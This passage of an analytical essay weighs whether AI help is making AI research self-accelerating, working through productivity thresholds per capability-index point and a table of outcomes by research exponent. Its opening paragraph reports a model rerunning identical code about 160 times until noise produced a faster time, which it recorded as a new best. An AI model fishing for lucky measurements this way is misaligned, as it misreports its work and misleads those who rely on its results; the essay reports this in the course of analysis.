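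Anthropic gives another example, in which Mythos Preview had optimised a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in search of a lucky measurement from a noisy test. It had noted a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473, about two standard deviations faster, as a new best. In 100 repeats of the same code, at least one result that fast is about 90% likely. The extra experiments did not improve the code, though they would count as activity in any record of the agent's work.

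A simpler explanation is the delay between research and release. A model released in the summer of 2026 uses methods that researchers chose and tested months earlier, with help from weaker AI models. Anthropic argues from this delay that the faster improvement up to Mythos Preview is not evidence of what Mythos Preview itself contributes. Redwood Research replies that if weaker models caused some of the acceleration, we should expect stronger ones to cause more. Both are right about the timing, and both arguments imply that the effect of the most recent models will be visible only in their successors.

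Growth in compute further complicates the comparison, because a faster rise in capabilities could have come from the rapid growth in chip capacity rather than from AI labour. Even if the rise was steady, AI labour may have contributed by preventing a slowdown, since steady progress in the Jones equation requires research effort to keep growing.

Of these explanations, the modest true gain in labour and the delay together seem sufficient. If AI help is worth closer to 1.5 times than four times, and has been for less than a year, we should expect little acceleration so far, whether or not experiments are the main limit. The explanation based on experiments may still be correct, but it isn't needed to account for the record so far.

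### How much help each new model would have to add

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a number that a laboratory could in principle measure. They estimate that a 1% rise in compute efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by 0.065 points, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Raising the index by one point takes an efficiency increase of 1/6.5, or about 15%, on a logarithmic scale. If r is 1, the acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each additional point adds more than 15% to research effort, the threshold given earlier.

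Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's fourfold gain, although they think that gain is very likely too high. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no conclusive benefit from AI in engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. This is below 15%, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration.

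The conclusion depends on r. At an r of 2, the threshold is 1/(2 × 6.5), or 7.7%, so a gain of 9% a point is enough. But a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by less than fourfold, because research also depends on experiments. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, the gain in research effort falls to about 4.8% a point, which is below the threshold. In the table, a product above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

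| r | Threshold per point | Product at 9% a point | Product at 4.8% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1.7 | 0.9 |

With the lower figure, r would have to exceed about 3.2, which is near the top of the published range. The estimates based on counting operations in the NanoGPT speed-run are only 0.4 to 0.5. A smaller productivity gain makes the condition even harder to meet. If AI help multiplies productivity by 1.55, research effort has risen by only about 1.5% per point.

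The 9% estimate also has two weaknesses. It combines a productivity gain reported for Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8, and it averages over a period in which the gains probably came late, since agents that can work alone for hours are recent. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have been about 17% a point, enough to cross the threshold even at an r of 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 affected research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

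A laboratory could measure the current gain with a randomised trial, like those proposed for labour and compute, in which some teams get a new model and others keep the previous one. The trial would have to compare the methods the teams found, rather than their code or how fast they felt they were working.
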